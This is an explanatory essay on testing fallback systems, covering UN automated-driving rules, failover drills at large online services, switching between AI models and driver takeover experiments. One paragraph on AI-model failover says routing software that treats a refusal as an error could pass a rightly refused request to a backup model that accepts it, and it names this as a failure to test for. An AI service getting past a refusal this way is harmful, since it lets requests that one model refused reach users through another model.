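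Some real faults won't be on the list, and the tests give no evidence about those. Injected faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. A tester usually disables one component completely, while a loose connector may cut in and out and an overheating computer may slow down long before it stops. Real faults can also occur together, as in the San Francisco blackout. Engineers would learn little about how a car copes with both a junction with its traffic lights out and an overloaded remote team by testing each separately. A test of one car also can't show what happens when many stop at once, as robotaxis did in Wuhan.

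Engineers can make the estimate more realistic by weighting each kind of fault by how often it occurs in service. A new vehicle has few service records, so they have to justify the weights by reference to similar systems and the vehicle's design. A regulator assessing whether the fallback is ready has to judge that justification as well as the test results.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first worldwide rules for vehicles that do all of the driving themselves, in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. It covers categories from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries can build the second text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), into their own law.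 According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, both texts have the same technical requirements, and GTR 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US.

Neither text took effect immediately. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected in about a month, but the official notice for R185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, allows six months for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, R185 will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. Individual countries can still opt out. GTR 26 has no common starting date for manufacturers. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, says that each country is expected to start incorporating some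 or all of such a regulation into its national rules, or explain in writing why it can't.

The co-chair of the group that drafted both texts told WP.29 in March 2026 what is distinctive about them. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records, he said that they rely more on three other things than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria:

- **a safety management system**, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for finding and controlling risks
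- **a safety case**, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell
- **monitoring and reporting** once vehicles are in service

The older UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, relies more on specified track tests. It also requires the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request.

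The new rules still require manufacturers to validate their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). UN News reports that simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An authority can also run its own track tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. But a late amendment, apparently to GTR 26, clarifies that most of the detailed track-test provisions apply when such testing "is conducted or required", in GlobalAutoRegs' summary. This implies that a vehicle could pass an assessment without a confirmatory track test.

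### What a vehicle must do when something fails

The new rules distinguish between automated driving that requires a person in the vehicle to be ready to take over when asked and automated driving that doesn't rely on anyone to take over. According to AUTOCRYPT, if the person in the first case is unavailable or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for what engineers usually call a minimal risk condition. This is the stable, stopped state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue.

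The duty to respond to failures covers more than the driving computer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed explanation with three kinds of problem: warnings from other vehicle systems, faults in the automated driving system itself, and faults that give no warning signal but that a driver would perceive, such as a flat tyre pulling the car to one side. This last kind is easy to leave out of an injection test, because there may be no sensor whose output the engineer can change.

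In a paper for the October meeting, the UK found that some requirements in R185 have no specific assessment provisions, and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirements. It asks whether countries should align the two, simplify the assessment section or remove it. The GlobalAutoRegs summary doesn't list the affected requirements, so it is unclear whether the mismatch matters much for fallbacks.

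#### What counts as a safe stop

The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or exactly where it should stop. Under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake, and possibly its hazard lights, on. Canada has proposed listing a traffic lane, a hard shoulder and a parking space as examples of resting positions.

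These places are not equally safe, but the reporting rules may not distinguish between them. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering organisation that proposed new wording in April 2026, pointed out that the rules require no report if the vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way.

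The drafters knew about this gap. In July they removed wording about the choice of stopping place from the guidance on this kind of report, but agreed to work later on cases where the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved again. The same revision counts it as a failure if the vehicle doesn't reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. This criterion helps close the gap only if the safety case specifies where the vehicle should stop.

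The effect on the statistics could be large. Suppose that a fleet's vehicles need to make 1,000 emergency stops in a year, that in two of them the vehicle never reaches a stable stop, and that in another 50 it stops somewhere dangerous. The PFD is 0.002 if only the first two count as failures, but 0.052, or 26 times higher, if all 52 do. A vehicle that always braked to a halt in its own lane, even on a motorway, could have an excellent record if only failures to reach a stable stop were counted.

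#### What else manufacturers would report

According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance also covers system failures that reduce a vehicle's ability to drive itself, including loss of redundancy, hardware failures and reduced computing capability. Reports of lost redundancy could be especially useful because they would show how often the fallback fails while the primary system still works. But they would include only failures that the vehicle or its operator detected, so regulators would still know little about latent ones.

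In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, asked that crash reports state whether a system failure occurred, whether the vehicle asked a person to intervene or began moving to a minimal risk condition, and whether it had remote help. It also asked for the number of miles driven, because crash counts can't support an evaluation without a denominator. For estimating readiness, the most useful denominator would be the number of times a vehicle needed its fallback. Ten fallback failures in a million miles could mean that the fallback failed all ten times it was needed, or ten times out of 10,000.

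### Lost connections and remote help

The new UN rules leave much of the question of remote help for later. Another UK paper for the October meeting distinguishes between four kinds:

- **Remote termination** disables automated driving until someone lifts the restriction.
- **Remote fleet management** means observing vehicles without driving them.
- **Remote assistance** gives a vehicle information while it continues to drive itself.
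- **Remote driving** puts a person elsewhere in control.

The effects of a lost connection depend on what the vehicle was using it for. If it was receiving advice, it still has its own driving system and may be able to wait or find another route. If someone was driving it remotely, it needs an onboard fallback immediately. Engineers can test either case by cutting the connection when help matters most, such as halfway through a junction. They should also test a slow connection and a remote operator who is too busy to answer, because these problems may be harder for the vehicle to detect.

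The UK paper suggests that countries might develop new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Remote assistance and connectivity are both topics for the next phase of UN work, for which draft proposals are due by January 2029. Until new requirements arrive, a manufacturer's own safety case will largely determine what counts as good behaviour in this situation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance would at least make it reportable if remote intervention differed from what the safety case described.

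China's national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working group that the country's national regulation was based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions. In the US, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed topics including remote assistance, safety cases and driverless deployment. The comment period is due to close on 31 July 2027.

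### Safety case or fixed tests

The best argument for relying on a safety case is that a regulator can't test a fallback often enough to establish its reliability. If a vehicle passes a prescribed test once, the regulator can say with 95% confidence only that the PFD in that situation is below 0.95. Three passes in a row lower this bound only to 0.63. A fixed list of tests could also lead manufacturers to design for the list, and would go out of date as vehicles change. In a comment published as the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, praised the new rules for being neutral about technology and use. Consumer Reports also sees value in requiring both a management system and a safety case, because a one-time document can't account for later software updates and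 new operating areas.

A safety case can also address questions that fault injection leaves open and a pass/fail test cannot answer. It can explain why the engineers chose certain faults, how common they expect each one to be, and why they trust the simulation.

The main argument against safety cases is that manufacturers write their own. Consumer Reports warns that they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", particularly in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road. It wants the regulator or outside experts to assess safety cases independently. The UN texts require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which Consumer Reports considers insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. This benchmark is particularly vague for fallbacks, because it is unclear what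 a careful human driver would do after suddenly losing their sight.

A single failure in a fixed test can be strong evidence of a problem, even though passing such tests is weak evidence of reliability. If a vehicle can't stop after losing its main computer on a dry, empty track, a regulator should not accept any written argument that its fallback is ready. A short list of compulsory tests could therefore set a minimum standard, with the safety case covering everything else. Independent assessors could also inject faults that the manufacturer didn't know about in advance. If the vehicle handled these as well as the faults in the safety case, that would be some evidence that the manufacturer's list of faults was not too narrow.

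## Failover drills in live computing services

Companies that run large online services can test their fallbacks far more often than vehicle makers can, because they can trigger a failover on the live system. By 2018, Facebook's engineers were moving traffic out of an entire data centre several times a week to check that the others could take over.

Practising on a copy of the system is safer, but a copy leaves out much of what determines whether a failover works, most obviously load. For example, if three data centres share a service's traffic equally and each runs at 70% of its capacity, the failure of one would require the other two to run at 105%. A failover on a lightly loaded copy would succeed without exposing this overload.

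The standby's data may also be out of date. If its database is 30 seconds behind the primary's and customers place 200 orders a second, a failover loses 6,000 orders. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* advises customers to check each test against targets for how long recovery may take and how much recent data may be lost.

Another problem is that a standby may start with an empty cache. A cache is a fast store of recent answers that saves a service from repeating database queries. If the cache normally handles 95% of requests, the database handles only 5%, so a standby with an empty cache sends the database 20 times its usual load.

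Live systems also accumulate settings that nobody copied to the test system, such as network addresses, permissions and timers. Optus's unusual timer for emergency calls was one such setting.

### Why services with backups still go down

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected public reports of 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud, from 2009 to 2015. They wanted to know why outages still happened when spare equipment was so common. They concluded that a backup helps only if the system detects the failure, the failover code works and the backup itself works, and they found outages where each of these had gone wrong:

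- One service monitored spikes in read and write requests but not in login requests, so it missed an overload.
- A controller failed to synchronise a data centre's backup generators.
- A primary network device and its backup had the same memory fault.

Some services also failed on the way back to normal. One had just recovered when millions of users reconnected and took it down again.

Upgrades were the most common known cause, at 16% of the 340 causes the researchers recorded, followed by network failures and software bugs at 15% each, configuration errors at 10% and overload at 9%. Some outages had several causes, and upgrades played a part in 54 of the 242 outages with a known cause, or 22%. The other 355 outages had no reported cause.

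We can't estimate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) from this study, because successful failovers rarely make the news. Better records would help, but according to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), cloud services still lack the kind of standard reliability evaluation that public bodies provide for cars.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many machines. They called 48 of these failures catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software had detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. Error-handling code is a small fallback, since it runs only after something has gone wrong.

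Many of the mistakes were elementary. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only wrote it to a log. In 8%, it shut down the whole system over an error that didn't require this. In another 2%, the programmer had left a note such as "TODO" instead of writing the code, and one of these omissions brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. A further 23% involved less obvious mistakes that any test that ran the faulty lines even once would have exposed. Simple tests or code reviews could therefore have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

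Three machines were enough to trigger 98% of the 198 failures, and unit tests, which are small automated tests that a programmer can run on one computer, could reproduce 77%. These results are a good reason to run small-scale tests before live drills.

The 92% figure is based on only 48 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 97%, and 21 of the cases came from a single program, HBase. The figure doesn't mean that error handling usually fails, because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, their sample leaves out the many errors that software handled correctly.

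### A drill from start to finish

Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, in *Maelstrom*, a 2018 paper from Facebook, describe the software that the company used to empty, or "drain", a failing data centre. Maelstrom follows a written procedure that lists the steps and the order they must happen in. Facebook used the same procedures in drills and in real emergencies. A drill for its messaging service, in which each user stays connected to one particular machine, went roughly as follows:

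1. **Prediction.** The engineers expect users to notice nothing.
2. **Scope.** They drain one data centre, the one that has gone longest without a test. They vary the time of day so that some drills fall at peak hours.
3. **First check.** Maelstrom confirms that the service is healthy and that any traffic which has to move first has already moved.
4. **New sessions.** It sends new connections to other data centres. In one test, the number of sessions in the drained data centre halved in about 25 minutes.
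5. **Old sessions.** Once few enough sessions remain, it restarts the machines in batches, which makes users' devices reconnect elsewhere. Restarting them all at once could overload the other data centres.
6. **Stop condition.** If a check fails or a step seems stuck, Maelstrom halts and alerts an operator. This happened once in every several dozen tests.
7. **Return and review.** Maelstrom restores the traffic. If users did notice something, the engineers find out why and schedule another test to verify the fix.

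Draining the messaging service took about an hour. A web service, whose requests can go to any machine, took ten minutes.

Before Facebook began regular drills, its emergency tools often no longer matched the systems they were meant to move, which delayed the response to real failures. The first drills covered only its web servers, took more than ten hours and were interrupted many times. After several years, the company could drain all user-facing traffic from any data centre in less than 40 minutes.

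Two of the problems that the paper describes arose during the return to normal, so a drill that ended once the data centre was empty would have missed them. In one drill, staff restored web traffic while a service it depended on was still drained. Nobody had known about the dependency. Errors rose with the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until an operator restored the service. The other problem arose after a real network failure, when Facebook switched data copying back on. The storage system tried to catch up at over ten times its normal rate and filled the network, which delayed users' requests.

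Maelstrom also worked in real emergencies. When cable cuts removed over 85% of a data centre's network capacity, operators moved most user-facing traffic away in about 17 minutes. In another case, a configuration change crashed every copy of a search component in one data centre. Facebook detected the crash in two minutes and moved the traffic in seven, but took 20 minutes to find the cause.

Veeraraghavan and colleagues credit the system with helping to resolve more than 100 failures. Like Auto GCAS's saves, this is a count of successes. Even 100 successes in a row would support only a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.03.

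An ordinary drain begins with an order to move traffic, so it doesn't test whether anyone would notice a failure. The data centre also keeps running throughout, unlike in a power cut. Facebook therefore ran a harsher quarterly "storm test" that cut one data centre off completely from the others.

### Drills at Google and Netflix

Google runs an annual disaster-recovery drill, DiRT, that lasts several days. According to Veeraraghavan and colleagues, it disconnects or shuts down one or more data centres and also tests how staff detect the problem, escalate it and recover. DiRT covers more of the stages from trigger to return than a drain does, but it is run far less often.

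Netflix made it routine to cause failures in a running system to see whether it keeps working, a practice it called chaos engineering. In InfoQ's *Chaos Engineering*, Netflix engineers describe Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down virtual machines at random. It runs only in working hours, so that engineers can respond quickly if a service fails. They report that all Netflix engineers came to design services that survive the loss of a machine "as a matter of course". This design habit may be the program's main benefit, since it extends to services that Chaos Monkey has not yet hit.

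A larger exercise, Chaos Kong, moves traffic out of an entire region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. Netflix reduced the time this took to under ten minutes and ran the exercise every few weeks, according to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) open-source blog. Netflix also uses fault injection, deliberately making requests between its services fail. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that generates and runs such experiments automatically, including ones that slow a component down instead of stopping it.

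### How often to run a drill

Software needs more frequent tests than a valve does, because engineers keep changing it. Suppose that once every 100 days, on average, somebody makes a change that silently breaks the failover, and that each drill finds the fault and leads to an immediate repair. The approximation λτ/2 is too rough when faults are this common. The exact average is

1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

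With λ at 0.01 per day, this gives:

| Time between drills | Share of the time that failover is broken |
|---|---|
| One year | 73% |
| Three months | 34% |
| One month | 14% |
| One week | 3% |

A company with this rate of change could hold an impressive annual drill and still have no working failover for most of the year.

Cloud companies advise their customers to test less often than Facebook does. Google Cloud suggests testing periodically, for example every quarter. AWS's *Experiment with failure using resilience testing to build recovery preparedness* suggests running full disaster-recovery tests once or twice a year because they are so extensive. Either schedule would be too infrequent for the example above, though a smaller service may change much less.

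The two companies also differ on where to test. Google Cloud prefers a staging environment that replicates the live one. AWS recommends starting in a test environment and then moving to controlled tests in production, one region at a time, because production tests represent a real recovery most accurately. AWS's order seems better when the main doubt is about load, data or settings. But a team that can't yet detect trouble quickly or undo a drill shouldn't run one on a service customers are using.

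### The case against rarely used fallbacks

Gabrielson (2019), an AWS engineer, argues in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* for removing most rarely used fallbacks instead of drilling them. He uses "fallback" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean a different mechanism that achieves the same result. He classes sending a request to another copy of the same component as failover, which he accepts.

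His main example is an Amazon outage from around 2001. The company's shopping website had begun to show delivery speeds for every product, and its web servers read these from caches. If a cache failed, the server queried the supply chain database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing delivery speeds.

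A test that disabled one cache would have passed, because the fault appeared only when many caches failed together. By then the code was months old. Gabrielson, writing for AWS, also argues that Amazon needed the caches only if the database couldn't handle every request, in which case falling back to it was dangerous.

The article recommends that engineers instead put the effort into making the primary more reliable, or return an error and let the caller try again. They can also send data out before anyone needs it. AWS does this with the temporary credentials that programs on its machines use. These credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short failure of the delivery system does no harm.

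If a service really needs a second method, Gabrielson recommends running both methods all the time. The service could send each request to both and choose at random which answer to use. A broken backup would then show up within minutes during normal operation. The load also stays the same when one method fails, because each was already handling every request.

At one request a second, such a backup would need only 50 minutes to collect the 2,995 successes that support a PFD below 0.001. But these requests all come from ordinary days, so they are poor evidence of how the backup will perform when something large breaks.

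Gabrielson's evidence comes from one company and may underrepresent fallbacks that worked, because they are less memorable. Still, the argument is persuasive for services made of interchangeable copies, and following it costs less than it might seem if the copies share the work. But sharing the work doesn't test spare capacity. If two data centres each run at 45% of capacity and one fails, the other has to run at 90%, and a drill is the only way to find out in advance whether it can.

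Drills are also necessary for fallbacks that nobody could run all the time, such as restoring a database from backups or showing customers a stripped-down page. For error-handling code inside a single program, the simple tests that Yuan and colleagues recommend would come before drills.

### When automatic failover made an outage worse

AWS had a major outage in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several fallbacks that failed or did harm.

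The first fault arose from a conflict between redundant copies of a program. Three independent copies updated the network addresses for the DynamoDB database service. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left no addresses. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers restored the addresses by hand.

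A second failure occurred during recovery. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers took about three hours to get the system working again.

The third failure involved load balancers, which spread requests across many machines. A separate system checks the health of those machines and takes bad ones out of service. During the recovery, it began checking new machines before their network connections were ready, so healthy machines repeatedly failed one check and passed the next. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the slowdown triggered an automatic failover away from whole groups of data centres, removing working machines when customers needed them.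 AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped.

For example, if ten healthy machines each run at 60% of capacity, the service needs at least six of them. If false alarms trigger the fallback and remove five, the other five would have to run at 120%, and requests start to fail, which is what the fallback was meant to prevent.

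AWS's remedy is to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A limit of three machines in the example would leave seven, each at 86%. But if five machines had really broken, the limit would keep two of them in service, and roughly two requests in seven would go to a broken machine. That is usually better than losing the whole service. An ordinary drill, in which engineers disable one group of data centres and watch the traffic move, would not have revealed the weakness that the limit addresses. To find it, they would have had to make healthy machines fail their checks.

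AWS's customer support site failed over to another region as designed, but a system that supplied account information then began sending it invalid answers. The site could bypass that system only if it gave no answer, so the invalid answers locked out legitimate users for almost three hours.

### Switching between AI models

In AI services, too, a wrong answer is the harder failure to detect. Many of these services can send a request to a second model if the first is unavailable. This is much like any other failover when the second model is a copy of the first in another data centre. A different model is a fallback in Gabrielson's sense, and it may respond to every request but do the job worse.

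OpenAI had a failure of this kind when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A router in ChatGPT was supposed to send each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the router had been down for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Users still got replies, so a monitor that counted replies would have reported good service.

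AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance* covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use other software as tools. For each kind of failure, AWS wants teams to write down in advance which fallback should activate, how much loss of capability is acceptable and how long recovery should take. It recommends injecting faults at least monthly outside production, blocking new releases that fail, and holding a drill with the operations team every quarter. (The EU AI Act is less specific: its Article 15 says that high-risk systems may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans".)

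The hard part is deciding how much loss of capability to accept, and measuring it. Small differences in accuracy per step add up in long tasks. If the primary model gets each step right 99% of the time and the backup 95%, the primary completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time and the backup about 60%. Testers can detect a gap that large with a few dozen tasks per model, but they would need about 200 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%.

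Agents also depend on exact formats. A tool may expect a date as year, month and day, and reject a request in any other form. Worse, the tool may accept the request and read 3/4 as 4 March when the model meant 3 April. Switching models mid-task is harder still, because the backup has to continue from the first model's notes and tool results, which may be too long for it to accept. A test that starts every task afresh on the backup would miss these problems.

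Safety settings may not carry over to the backup model either. The two models may have different filters and interpret the same instructions differently. If the routing software treats a refusal as an error, it could send a request that the first model rightly refused to a second model that accepts it. A failover test should therefore include requests that the service should refuse. The backup would have to refuse 299 of these in a row to support a claim that it lets through fewer than 1%.

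Gabrielson's remedy works fairly well for checking quality, formats and safety settings. A company could send 2% of its ordinary requests to the backup model every day and compare the results. It would learn little about capacity, because the backup's load would rise fiftyfold in an outage and could exceed its provider's per-customer limit. AWS's monthly tests might also miss a capacity problem if the test environment sends few requests.

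To test the limit, the company would have to move all of its traffic to the backup at a busy hour. Even that can't reproduce a day when a large provider fails and many of its customers switch to the same competitor within minutes. A contract for reserved capacity would probably protect against that risk better than another drill.

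## Experiments on people as the fallback

Cloud companies can rehearse a failover every week with the machines they would use in an emergency. Rehearsing with people is harder because practice and advance notice change how they respond. Many automated cars still depend on a person as their fallback. In Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road the whole time. In Level 3, the driver can answer emails but has to take over when the car issues a takeover request.

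### What a takeover experiment measures

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator and plays a game or reads while the car drives. A stopped vehicle then blocks the lane, and the car issues a takeover request. Researchers record when the participant looks up, when their hands reach the wheel, and when they first brake or steer by more than a set amount, often 10% of the brake pedal's travel or 2 degrees of steering. The takeover time is the time from the request to this first braking or steering. Some also measure how well the participant then drives, for example how hard they brake and how close they come to a collision.

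A fast takeover can still be a poor one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven. In another, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice.

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) describes an experiment on public roads in Gothenburg that suggests why. Thirty Volvo employees used a car that seemed to drive itself, although a researcher was driving it from the back seat. After each takeover request, they had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel. At the moment of the request, 37% of their gaze was on the road. One second later, only 8% was, because most had looked at the instrument display, which showed the message and a countdown. Their attention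 to the road took about 15 seconds to return to normal. A participant could therefore take over on time without knowing what was in front of the car.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of takeover times, covering 520 mean times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between experimental conditions, not between drivers.

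To find out what caused the differences, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available instead of short | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of visual only | −1.41 s |

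The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time available, and often used the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A low average is therefore not always a good design target. The averages are also somewhat too low because they leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish how much time is safe, since crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

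### How many drivers would be too late

In *Measuring the Transition Window in Conditional Automation*, Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues looked for the shortest takeover notice each driver could manage with. Forty people answered emails in a simulator while the car drove through traffic jams, and their pay depended on how well they answered. Each driver faced 12 takeovers, starting with about 7.5 seconds' notice, which the researchers shortened after each success. A takeover counted as a success if the driver reacted about as early as people who had been watching the road throughout.

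Most participants ended with 4 to 5 seconds' notice, and the 85th percentile was about 6.5 seconds. To estimate how many drivers would need more than a given time, suppose that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow drivers, with a median of 4.75 seconds. The standard deviation of the logarithms is then

σ = ln(6.5/4.75) / 1.036 = 0.30

where 1.036 is the number of standard deviations from the median to the 85th percentile. The share of drivers who need more than T seconds is

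1 − Φ(ln(T/4.75) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives:

| Time allowed | Drivers who would be too late |
|---|---|
| 5 s | 43% |
| 7 s | 10% |
| 10 s | 0.7% |
| 15 s | less than 0.01% |

The mean of this distribution is about 5 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 allows drivers at least 10 seconds, but about one in 140 would still be too late.

The true share of drivers who would miss the ten-second limit is probably higher, because the participants had practised. If a first takeover takes a second longer, as Zhang and colleagues found, 1.7% would miss the limit. If one driver in 50 is also asleep or ill, the share rises to 3.7%, and extending the limit to 15 seconds would only reduce it to 2%. A late driver doesn't necessarily crash, because the regulation requires the car to stop itself, but safety then depends on the car doing so.

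Newer results also suggest that more time alone isn't enough for the slowest drivers. Gaspar, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control*, pooled several simulator studies and found that some drivers failed to resume control whether they had 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds' notice. The success rate was lowest with 4 seconds, but it was also lower with 10 than with 6, 8 or 15. Drivers who succeeded usually began to take over within a few seconds, even when they had longer. A driver who has done nothing by then may have missed or misunderstood the request.

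Some cars give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations their automation couldn't handle. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest mean in the 129 studies, 0.69 seconds, would have been too slow.

### What participants expect

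Most takeover experiments give people more warning than real driving does. A commuter might go weeks without an urgent request to take over, whereas participants know that the researchers are studying takeovers and watching them. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant faced nine takeovers, each requested 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started.

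Simulators could have the opposite effect, because participants who can't be hurt have less reason to hurry. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite an experiment in which people took over faster on real roads than in simulators. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

### Takeovers on real roads

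*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review, reports a mean of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. The drivers were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a customer who is reading would take over.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues seated each of eight Dutch driving examiners at a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car in real traffic jams. The examiners watched the road on a screen while a hidden driver drove. They were free to look away but generally kept watching the traffic. Experts thinking aloud for a researcher on a short ride probably pay more attention than most owners would after a year with the car.

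The largest set of real takeovers cited here is from Level 2 cars. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in everyday use, then selected 6,206 in which the driver wasn't simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off.

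In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

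This shows that danger can still be growing after an experiment stops timing. It doesn't prove that the drivers drove badly, since a car that brakes behind a slower one keeps closing until their speeds match. The data contain only takeovers that happened, so they can't show how often drivers should have taken over and didn't.

### Failures without a takeover request

In a silent failure, the automation misses a hazard or stops working and gives no warning, so the driver has to notice the problem without help and then take over.

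Warnings make a large difference. In a simulator experiment described in UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, the probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and up to 52% without one. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites another study in which 75% of participants couldn't keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning.

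Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator with silent failures such as an undetected pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, which gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.15. They did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first.

Ordinary drivers might do even worse than the participants, who had all already practised on one silent failure. Three of the four groups also had a display that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both. The hazards, or clues to them, were visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

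The experiment also defined success generously. Once a driver braked or steered far enough, the simulator skipped the rest of the event as if the car had avoided the hazard. The average lead time, apparently the time left before the collision, was 1.1 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 16.5 m. Braking at 4 m/s², as in the earlier example, the car needs 28.1 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at 9.6 m/s. Much harder braking or a swerve might avoid the collision, but the experiment didn't test whether the drivers could do either.

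### Long, uneventful use

Attention falls quickly when people have nothing to do. In the Gothenburg experiment, participants looked at the road 41% of the time while the car seemed to drive itself, compared with 75% when they drove. Their longest glance away lasted about five minutes, versus 3.6 seconds when they drove. After only a couple of hours on public roads, most participants in *Do you trust me?* didn't intervene when the car suddenly swerved around a hazard. Not intervening was reasonable if the car was handling the hazard, but a driver who has learned to leave hazards to the car may also do so when it makes a mistake.

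Skills fade more slowly, and some fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If drivers are similar, they will remember how to brake but get worse at judging when they need to. An hour-long experiment can't measure this loss, which takes months or years.

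### Checking whether the driver is ready

Many cars use a camera to monitor where the driver is looking. Gaze predicts to some extent whether a takeover will succeed. In the experiment with emails, drivers who were looking at the road at the critical moment usually succeeded, even with short notice. Those looking down succeeded about half the time overall, but 82% of the time with 7 to 7.5 seconds' notice.

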